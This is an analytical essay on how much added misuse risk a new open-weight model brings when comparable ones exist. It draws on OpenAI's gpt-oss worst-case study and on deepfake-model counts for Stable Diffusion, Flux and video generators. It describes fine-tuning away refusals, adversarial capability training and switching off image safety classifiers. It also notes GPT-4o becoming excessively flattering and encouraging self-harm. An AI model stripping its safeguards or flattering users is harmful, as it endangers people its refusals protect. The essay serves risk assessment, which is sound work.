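# What a second open-weight model adds when a comparable one is already public

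## What equal benchmark scores leave out

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on a suitable computer. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on their developers' servers, and users reach them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the stricter term "open source" for releases that include training data and code as well as weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

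A developer who publishes weights, like the sites that host them, can stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies that people already hold, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and those people can pass them on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million monthly downloads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still considers takedowns a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to anyone motivated enough to look for a copy elsewhere.

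Open-weight models remain available once released. People will still have the earlier model whatever the later developer decides, so an assessment of the later model can fairly subtract what people could already do with the earlier one. Anything the later model adds will also remain available permanently.

Developers have good reasons to count only the risk a new model adds to that from models already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that a model which merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives a practical reason, which is that added risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Comparable models are also now easy to find. In Mozilla's ranking for 1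 September 2026, based on an index of benchmark results, closed models took the first four places and open ones the next four.

Models are usually compared by their benchmark scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) converted scores into time, and in December 2026 put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Two models are at capability parity if they score about the same on the main published benchmarks. Parity is useful to know, but it doesn't show who can run each model, on what machine, or how easily. OpenAI has conceded that scores are not the only factor.

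### The marginal-risk framework

The usual way of subtracting what already exists comes from a paper by Kapoor and colleagues. In early 2024, researchers were drawing opposite conclusions from the fact that both open language models and the internet could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The paper proposed assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow, in six steps borrowed from threat modelling in computer security. It illustrates these steps with examples that include the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities.

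1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Individual hackers, small groups and states all search for vulnerabilities.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks.
3. Establish the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections, scan their own systems and pay outsiders who report bugs.
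4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model.
5. Judge how easily society can defend against whatever is new. Language models had also extended the coverage of a fuzzing tool that defenders use.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools.

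Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but that conclusion was specific to its time. By November 2026, the French developer Mistral was advertising its open model Large 4 by its score on an index of finding, reproducing and fixing vulnerabilities, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The steps used to reach the conclusion have held up better. In the same paper, applying them to sexual images altered without the subject's consent gave the opposite result, largely because a fine-tuned image model, once shared, lets non-experts do what had taken skill in Photoshop. That argument relied on ease of use and did not involve benchmark scores.

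Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps and found six of them incomplete. They acknowledged that their own method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover threats nobody has thought of.

How much a second open model appears to add also depends on the baseline. Some work has mainly compared open models with closed models and older technology, though it allowed for other baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI systems from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and reports that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Only the baseline that includes existing models can show what a second open model adds, though the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small additions can amount to a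 large one.

### Available and usable

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, which a release determines, from access, the practical needs someone must meet to use what is available. It groups those needs under resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, tools, licences and the skill required) and utility (such as languages, input length and documentation).

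A comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with DeepSeek v3 shows how much two leading open models can differ. Both were among the top scorers on a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025, and both were far too large for a home computer. Buying the hardware to run them was roughly similar in price. Llama needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers, and DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the larger H200s, which cost about $256,000. The gap was much wider for people who rented the models from providers, which bill by the token, a fragment of text. A million tokens of output cost $16 from Llama and $1.10 from DeepSeek. Llama also supported only eight languages, while DeepSeek v3 supported dozens. These differences would matter a great deal to someone with a small budget and a request in Swahili.

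Solaiman and colleagues observe that a simple interface improves access for people who cannot program, including malicious people as much as subject experts.

### What a later release can add

A second model may be better suited to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data to change what it does. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found that families of models fine-tuned from the same original vary widely in size. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts derivatives, the modified or repackaged copies of a released model, using a tag that names the parent, but it excludes copies that were only converted to run locally. Excluding them makes sense for measuring development work, but a person with an ordinary computer is likely to want one of those converted copies.

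Licences differ too. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use, change and redistribution. Someone planning a crime has little reason to obey a licence, and Kapoor and colleagues call restrictions on use hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. If a licence affects misuse, it probably does so through law-abiding companies that host a model, write software for it or publish improved versions. Even these companies may not keep the original terms, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that models derived from others tend to move from restrictive licences to more permissive ones.

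Smaller versions of a model can run on cheaper hardware. A developer can publish a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one, and anyone can quantize a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the memory needed to load Llama 3.1 405B from 810 gigabytes to 405. An eight-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

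The user then needs an inference engine, the software that loads a model's weights and runs it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, reports that fragmented tools and a steep learning curve are significant barriers. A model is easier to run if it works in a popular engine on release, and easier still if it has clear documentation. Detailed technical papers also help others reproduce a method, whatever their purpose.

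Adoption is partly a result of everything else on the list, but it may also be a cause. A widely used model attracts guides, bug fixes and converted copies, so it can become easier to use than an equally capable rival. Download counts for the original model show only part of its adoption because they leave out modified versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of model downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two modifications removed from their source.

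The last item is weaker built-in safeguards. Mistral claimed that Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of harmful requests on average across three tests, the highest rate among open models, and warned that the protections on its API do not automatically come with the weights. Refusals trained into the weights remain when the model is downloaded, but Tse and colleagues note that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove them. A later model that refuses less therefore adds most for people who cannot do the fine-tuning, and little even for them if somebody has already published a copy of the earlier model altered so that it no longer refuses.

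### Putting numbers on an addition

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates from the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If each actor makes one attempt, a simpler version is enough to compare two open models for one class of actor:

*added harm = number of actors × (chance of success with both models − chance with the earlier model alone) × harm per success*

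The term in brackets is the incremental uplift, meaning what people can do with both models that they could not do with the earlier one alone. It includes both models because the earlier one is still available, and an actor can pick whichever works better or combine them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 people want to commit a certain fraud. Each has a 4 per cent chance of success unaided and 10 per cent with a capable model, and each success costs the victim $5,000. An earlier open model is capable enough, but only 20 of the 300 own a machine that can run it. A later model with the same benchmark scores comes in a small version that runs on a laptop, so all 300 can now run a capable model at home.

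If running a model at home is the only option, the 20 gain nothing. The other 280 each gain six percentage points, and the added harm is 280 × 0.06 × $5,000, or $84,000. Suppose instead that all 300 could already rent the earlier model cheaply from a hosting company that does not monitor its customers. Their chance is then 10 per cent both before and after the small version appears, so the added harm is zero, even though the number of people able to run a model at home has grown from 20 to 300.

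Most real situations would fall somewhere in between. If 100 of the 300 have no suitable machine and avoid hosts for fear of leaving a payment record, the small version adds 100 × 0.06 × $5,000, or $30,000. The figure depends on how many people a payment record deters, which no benchmark measures.

The formula is crude. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to reach bigger or better-defended victims. The formula can include people who would not otherwise have tried by setting their initial chance of success to zero, but it needs separate terms for repeated attempts, richer targets, and any help the later model gives defenders.

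### Binding constraints

In the example, the small version did harm only where hardware was the obstacle. An added model matters for misuse when it loosens an actor's binding constraint, the obstacle that actually stops that person or group. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time, and any of these may be the binding constraint. A laptop-sized model does nothing for a state agency with its own data centre. A fraudster who already writes convincing messages but cannot move the money gains nothing from a laptop-sized model, or from any other language model that only writes better messages.

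Finding the constraint on an attack requires evidence about the attack as well as the model. Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and others asked experts which steps of a cyberattack consume at least a tenth of its total resources, then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. Few developers do this. According to Tse and colleagues, most current evaluations do not even compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

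One group of users can also remove a constraint that limits another. Tse and colleagues divide users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. An ordinary user cannot strip the safeguards from a large model, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result. A better base for fine-tuning may therefore help people who have never fine-tuned anything, because they can use the versions others publish.

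All of this is hard to observe because real releases seldom change one thing at a time. In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta released it under an Apache 2.0 licence and had worked with Apple to optimise it for a particular Mac. If Glimmer turned up in misuse more often than an equally capable rival, its size, its licence, the work with Apple and Meta's name would all be plausible explanations. Comparing real models can make one cause more likely than another, but it cannot isolate that cause perfectly.

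## gpt-oss: how OpenAI compared a new release with existing open models

OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, when several Chinese developers already offered strong open models. Before the release, five OpenAI researchers tried to find out whether the larger model would add anything dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as they could make it and compared the result with models already available.

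Developers of earlier open models often estimated misuse by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. This measures the model as released, but a determined attacker will modify it first. Wallace and colleagues also put more weight on the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology than OpenAI had in previous releases, because a developer can do little after releasing the weights.

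### The assumed attacker

OpenAI considered an attacker who is rich and skilled, though well short of a leading AI company. This person or group understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but they could train an existing one much further.

The researchers took on this role themselves, using OpenAI's own training tools. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, one to be as capable as possible in biology, and one to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. The version trained only to stop refusing turned down almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but the researchers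 left that out because they thought extra training was unlikely to help much there.

At the framework's "High" capability level, a model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, such a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. In the study, an expert alters the model, but the threshold concerns what a novice could do with it.

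For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they ran a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless.

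### Biology: close on most tests, ahead on one

OpenAI ran four biology tests itself and four more with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. The table gives the results for the version of gpt-oss trained for biology.

| Test | What it measures | Against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions whose answers few people outside the field know | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point ahead |
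| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 | Behind |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Behind |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Significantly ahead | Behind |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expertise | About 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About equal |

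The lead on TroubleshootingBench deserves more attention than the near-ties. OpenAI built the test from protocols that scientists with doctorates had used in their own labs and that are not available online. The scientists introduced a mistake into each protocol and described the failed result, and the model had to explain what had gone wrong. A novice whose experiment fails needs much the same help, so this test probably comes closer than a test of textbook knowledge to measuring what most limits a novice.

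The released gpt-oss also beat the open rivals on this test, so its lead did not depend on the adversarial training. However, the test has only 52 protocols, and every model, including o3, scored below the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4 per cent, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On Tacit Knowledge, every model passed the 80th-percentile expert score of 63 per cent, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent.

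### Half the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit how much dangerous biology gpt-oss learned. It filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, the large body of text a model first learns from, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

To see whether cutting gpt-oss's biology data had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected it to do better in biology once they had trained both models to stop refusing, but the two scored about the same.

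When a dataset is halved, the remaining half may still contain much of the same knowledge. The two models being compared also differ in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect. Casper and colleagues compare the result with several studies in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks. They suggest that whether filtering works may depend on how it is done, but note that precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

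Wallace and colleagues suggested, as a possible reassurance, that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology data. But they acknowledged that restoring the filtered documents could raise its scores further. Either way, the halved data is little reason to think that gpt-oss adds less in biology than a rival model trained without such a cut.

### Cybersecurity: little gain and no open rival

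There were two kinds of cybersecurity tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. In cyber ranges, it has to carry out every step of an operation on a small emulated network.

Training for cybersecurity raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI puts the altered model three percentage points behind o3 on these challenges. Every model scored 0 per cent on all five cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but the model card reports none.

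The researchers attributed the small gain partly to gpt-oss never having refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training in such skills.

These results are evidence that gpt-oss was not very dangerous in cybersecurity by itself. They are much weaker evidence about what it added to other open models, because o3 was the only outside comparison. The study doesn't show whether gpt-oss was better or worse at these challenges than DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. The cyber ranges could not have shown this without hints, because every model scored zero on them.

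The reassurance about cybersecurity also did not last long. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that Z.AI's open GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits.

### From close scores to a small marginal risk

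In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small, because its capabilities were limited in absolute terms and close to those of existing open models. They went slightly further in the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, writing that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. The study measured capability, which is only one part of harm.

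OpenAI's researchers adversarially trained gpt-oss but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, because they lacked the capacity to train every rival. They say the comparison therefore underestimates the worst that the rivals could do.

That flaw mostly strengthens their conclusion. Suppose, with invented scores, that the altered gpt-oss gets 50 per cent on a test and an unaltered rival gets 47, an apparent lead of three points. If the same training would have raised the rival to 51, gpt-oss would be a point behind in a fair comparison. As long as training doesn't make the rival worse, the published lead is at least as large as the lead a fair comparison would find.

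Much of gpt-oss's lead may have come from changes that an attacker could make to any of these models. Most of its improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, and Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were generally tested without browsing. Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate how much browsing might add by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1. They also compared the released gpt-oss with the other models, all without browsing, and on most tests another open model matched or nearly matched it.

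The argument has limits. The researchers admit that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get stronger results from gpt-oss than they did. Nobody knows whether that attacker's results with Kimi K2 would improve as much. Some margins of error were also several percentage points wide, enough to hide a difference as large as the one SecureBio measured.

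The baseline also changed during the work. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, then the most capable open model available, and found the altered gpt-oss generally ahead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this approach relies on "a moving target". OpenAI was right to add the new models to its baseline, but the approach lets a developer erase an uncomfortable lead by waiting for a rival to release a comparable model. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level without any one large step.

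### What the scores left out

Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only factor in a model's marginal risk. They listed this among the study's limitations and named three others that might matter: how easy a model is to fine-tune, how easy it is to run, and how often it states false information as fact.

How easy a model is to run matters to most people, though hardly to an attacker with a million dollars. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b to run on machines with as little as 16. OpenAI tested only the larger model, which was reasonable for a study of the worst case, so the results could not show what the smaller one added for someone without access to expensive hardware.

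Running costs can matter to a skilled attacker too. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching openly published code for flaws, though so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. If two models are equally likely to succeed but one costs $1 per attempt and the other 10 cents (invented prices), 367 attempts cost $367 with the first and about $37 with the second. An attacker who wants to search thousands of programs might go ahead only at the lower price.

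The study also provides little information about how easy the models are to fine-tune. It estimates what a large budget can achieve, but not what a hobbyist could do with a few hundred dollars or whether that money would achieve more with gpt-oss than with Qwen3. Outside reviewers had asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about attackers with fewer resources. OpenAI added an explanation but left estimates of those attackers' costs for later.

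Factual errors could make gpt-oss less useful to an attacker than its scores suggest. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 78 per cent of the time without web browsing, compared with 75 per cent for o4-mini. A novice would follow mistakes that an expert might catch. The model card has no equivalent figures for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so accounting for errors could show that gpt-oss adds either less or more to what those models already offer than the scores suggest.

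### Equal scores and different answers

Even if scores were all that mattered, equal totals would not mean that a second model adds nothing. Suppose an earlier open model and a later one each solve 40 of the 100 tasks in a test, and 30 of those tasks are the same. Each model then solves ten tasks that the other cannot. Someone with both can solve:

*40 + 40 − 30 = 50 tasks*

The incremental uplift is ten percentage points, even though the scores are identical. It would be zero if both models solved the same 40 tasks, and 40 points, as much as the earlier model provides alone, if they solved none of the same tasks.

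Some of that uplift could be luck. A language model often gives different answers to the same question, so a second run of the earlier model might solve a few tasks it missed the first time. A fair test would therefore allow the same total number of attempts with and without the later model. If two runs of the earlier model solve 46 tasks between them, and one run of each model together solve 50, the later model has added four.

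The user also has to recognise the right answer. This is easy in a capture-the-flag challenge, because finding the hidden text proves that the attack worked. A novice with two conflicting explanations of a failed experiment has no such proof and might have to try both, which takes time and materials. The extra ten tasks are therefore more useful in cybersecurity than in biology.

Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions repeatedly and took its most common answer, but this did not improve its scores. They mention combining it with other models as a method that might help, but they did not try it. They published only each model's total on each test, so readers cannot tell which questions the models both answered correctly. OpenAI found that no single open model consistently beat the others in biology, which suggests that the models have somewhat different strengths. It could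 have checked the overlap with little extra work, since it had already run the models on the same questions.

### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release. Its reviewers read an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and preliminary results from an altered o4-mini. OpenAI received their comments before running the experiments on gpt-oss.

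METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, although the totals in METR's table add up to eight. OpenAI followed five of METR's seven suggestions for getting the model to perform at its best, but only two of the six for additional tests. OpenAI had asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which may have limited how many tests it could add.

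METR considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed, which was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This omission is serious because the margin may have been narrow. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. The outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would have left a major gap.

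OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not "significantly advance" what open models could do in biology, but it published no numerical threshold for this comparison either. The lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance, but OpenAI itself judged whether the lead was large enough to matter.

METR had no say in that judgement, and it assessed neither the model's overall capabilities nor the merits of releasing the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account. OpenAI did not ask it to consider what would happen if an organisation with more resources than the assumed attacker retrained gpt-oss. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. This is one of the most plausible ways for an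 expert's work to reach a novice, and the case where ease of fine-tuning would matter most.

Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. That is a fair description of the decision, because OpenAI set the thresholds, kept them private and judged the results through its own Safety Advisory Group. The company did take outside advice, and it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from all its reviewers.

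### Few developers test altered models

OpenAI nevertheless did more than most developers of open models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met the paper's criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

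PE stands for proportional evaluation, which means testing a model for the specific risks of publishing its weights. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing practices largely fail to do this because they were designed for closed models. Casper, who also worked on the RAND study, and his colleagues argue that developers need to test an open model both as released and after someone has tampered with it.

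By that standard, the gpt-oss study tested the right kind of model. Few others did. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models without presenting comparable evaluations.

The shortage of such tests also makes later comparisons harder. If the developers of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking had published results for altered versions of their models, OpenAI could have roughly compared them with its own results and would have had less need to retrain its competitors' models. Without those results, each new developer must either retrain every rival's model or compare its own altered model with unaltered ones.

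## Image and video generators: which model becomes the base for sexual deepfakes

Image generators offer better evidence of how much it matters that one model is easier to fine-tune than another, which OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did not measure. People publish thousands of altered versions of image generators on hosting sites, where researchers can count them and often see which model each one came from.

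A sexual deepfake is a realistic explicit image or video of an identifiable person, made without that person's consent. The model must be able to produce explicit imagery and to reproduce a particular person's likeness. A base model may learn either ability in training, or somebody may add it later by fine-tuning. Two models that produce equally good pictures can therefore differ in how much fine-tuning they need before they can make sexual deepfakes.

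Researchers mostly avoid searching for the deepfakes themselves, for legal and ethical reasons. Many instead count "NSFW" ("not safe for work") material, which also includes depictions of invented people and consenting adults.

### Stable Diffusion 1.x

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.x, a series of open-weight image generators, between August and October 2022. In April, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, a closed model that also made realistic images. OpenAI filtered its training data, blocked explicit requests and checked the images the model produced. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people.

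Stability AI did much less to prevent sexual misuse. It trained the model on LAION-5B, a loosely curated set of web images that contained a great deal of pornography and, as a researcher later found, some child sexual abuse material. The release included a classifier to block explicit images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. The licence was effectively unenforceable. The company did not publicly report any testing for such misuse.

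At first, people who misused the model mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022 a new technique let users train the model to reproduce a particular person's appearance from a handful of photographs. Volunteers soon built simple interfaces and trained versions of the model further on explicit material. After that, anyone with a few pictures on social media could become a target. The original model was no more capable, so its benchmark score would not have reflected the much larger number of potential victims.

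### What happened to Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after automatically filtering adult images out of the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he argued that an open model could safely contain images of children or explicit images, but not both. He added that users could fine-tune explicit content back in.

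Many users were angry, and Artnet News reported complaints that the company had betrayed the spirit of open source by taking control away from them. Most users then built on other versions. The table uses counts that Kamachee and colleagues collected from Civitai, the most popular site for sharing altered image and video models. The third column comes from dividing the other figures.

| Family | NSFW models | Other models (approximate) | NSFW models per other model | Hits for NSFW images |
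|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 76,000 | 0.49 | More than 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 930 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 28,000 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering the data and less explicit use. The counts support that, but people also built far fewer models of every kind on 2.x than on 1.x, with about 200 times fewer NSFW models and about 80 times fewer others. Most of the drop in NSFW models therefore reflects a general loss of interest. The part specific to explicit content is the fall in the ratio of NSFW to other models from 0.49 to 0.20, a factor of about two and a half.

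The filter may also have caused some of the general loss of interest. If the people who made explicit models also wrote guides and tools that everyone used, their departure would have made 2.x less attractive to others. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not produce explicit images, though a few forum comments are weak evidence about a community.

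Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the component that connects words with images, with one that recognized far fewer celebrities and artists. Mostaque told users that they would need to fine-tune those back in as well. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* listed the loss of famous artists' names, rather than of explicit images, as users' main complaint. For anyone making deepfakes, the filter made 2.0 worse at explicit imagery and the new encoder made it worse at famous faces, and the counts cannot separate the two effects.

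*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face about two years later. Most of those downloads presumably had nothing to do with deepfakes, but they show that a newer version from the same developer had not displaced the old one. For sexual deepfakes, Stable Diffusion 2.0 seems to have added very little to what people could already do with 1.5, and it did not reduce the harm that 1.5 allowed.

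### SDXL and Flux

Stability AI's SDXL did draw people away from 1.x. It had the highest proportion of NSFW models of the three generations, and its image count is probably too low because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results for each of the three search terms. Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI went back to training on explicit images, but SDXL's technical report gives no details about such content, so they infer this partly from how people used the model. SDXL is therefore weaker evidence about filtering than 2.0, for which Stability AI announced the filter.

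SDXL did not fully replace 1.5. Together the two had about five million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, and 1.5 accounted for more than half.

In August 2024 another company, Black Forest Labs, released an open image generator called Flux. Hawkins and colleagues studied what people had built on it by the end of that year. They began with models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, and found 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

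To compare base models, Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They removed rarely used variants and plain copies, then classified the remaining 15,349 by name and description, without generating any images.

| | Stable Diffusion, all versions | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Made to depict an identifiable person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
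| Openly labelled as sexual | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |
| Civitai downloads of variants depicting identifiable people | 759,049 | 721,705 |

About 96 per cent of the variants depicting identifiable people targeted women. Flux had almost as many downloads in this category after five months as Stable Diffusion after more than two years. Its share kept rising. By December 2024, 44 per cent of the month's new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

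The proportion openly labelled as sexual was nearly the same for both families. Flux may therefore have appealed to these users mainly because it reproduced real people well. However, Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many uploaders hid a sexual purpose to stay within the sites' rules.

The comparison depends heavily on how uploaders named their variants. It covers fewer than 1,900 deepfake variants on Civitai, a small fraction of the 34,439 with the "Celebrity" tag. Uploaders may have been more likely to put "Flux" in a title while the model was new, to set their work apart from Stable Diffusion variants. If so, naming habits partly explain Flux's lead in the raw count. The difference between 29 and 7 per cent is harder to explain that way, unless people who made deepfakes named their models differently from everyone else.

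Flux also provides the best sign in these studies that a later model increased the total instead of just taking users from an earlier one. Uploads tagged "Celebrity" across all base models jumped in August 2024 and reached almost 2,400 in December. If people had only switched from Stable Diffusion to Flux, the total would have stayed about the same. Civitai's growth or the spread of online tutorials might explain part of the rise.

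Flux, however, improved on its predecessors. Hawkins and colleagues attribute its popularity to better images and a design that made fine-tuning cheaper. Nobody has tested how many people would have switched for cheaper fine-tuning alone.

### Ten families of video models

Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in video. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They found ten families, each made up of one developer's named series and everything derived from it. One was Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

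They then looked for places where they could count explicit and other material separately. Most of the more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups they explored did not let them count search results, so they settled on six Reddit forums (three for NSFW material and three for other AI images and videos), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models to evade its moderation. The table shows five of the ten families. Each figure is a percentage of the hits for all the families counted in that column.

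| Family | Reddit, other forums | Reddit, NSFW forums | Civitai and archive, other models | Civitai and archive, NSFW models | Civitai, other videos | Civitai, NSFW videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16 | 40 | 41 | 62 | 91 | 94 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24 | 46 | 9 | 8 | – | – |
| HunyuanVideo | 9 | 6 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
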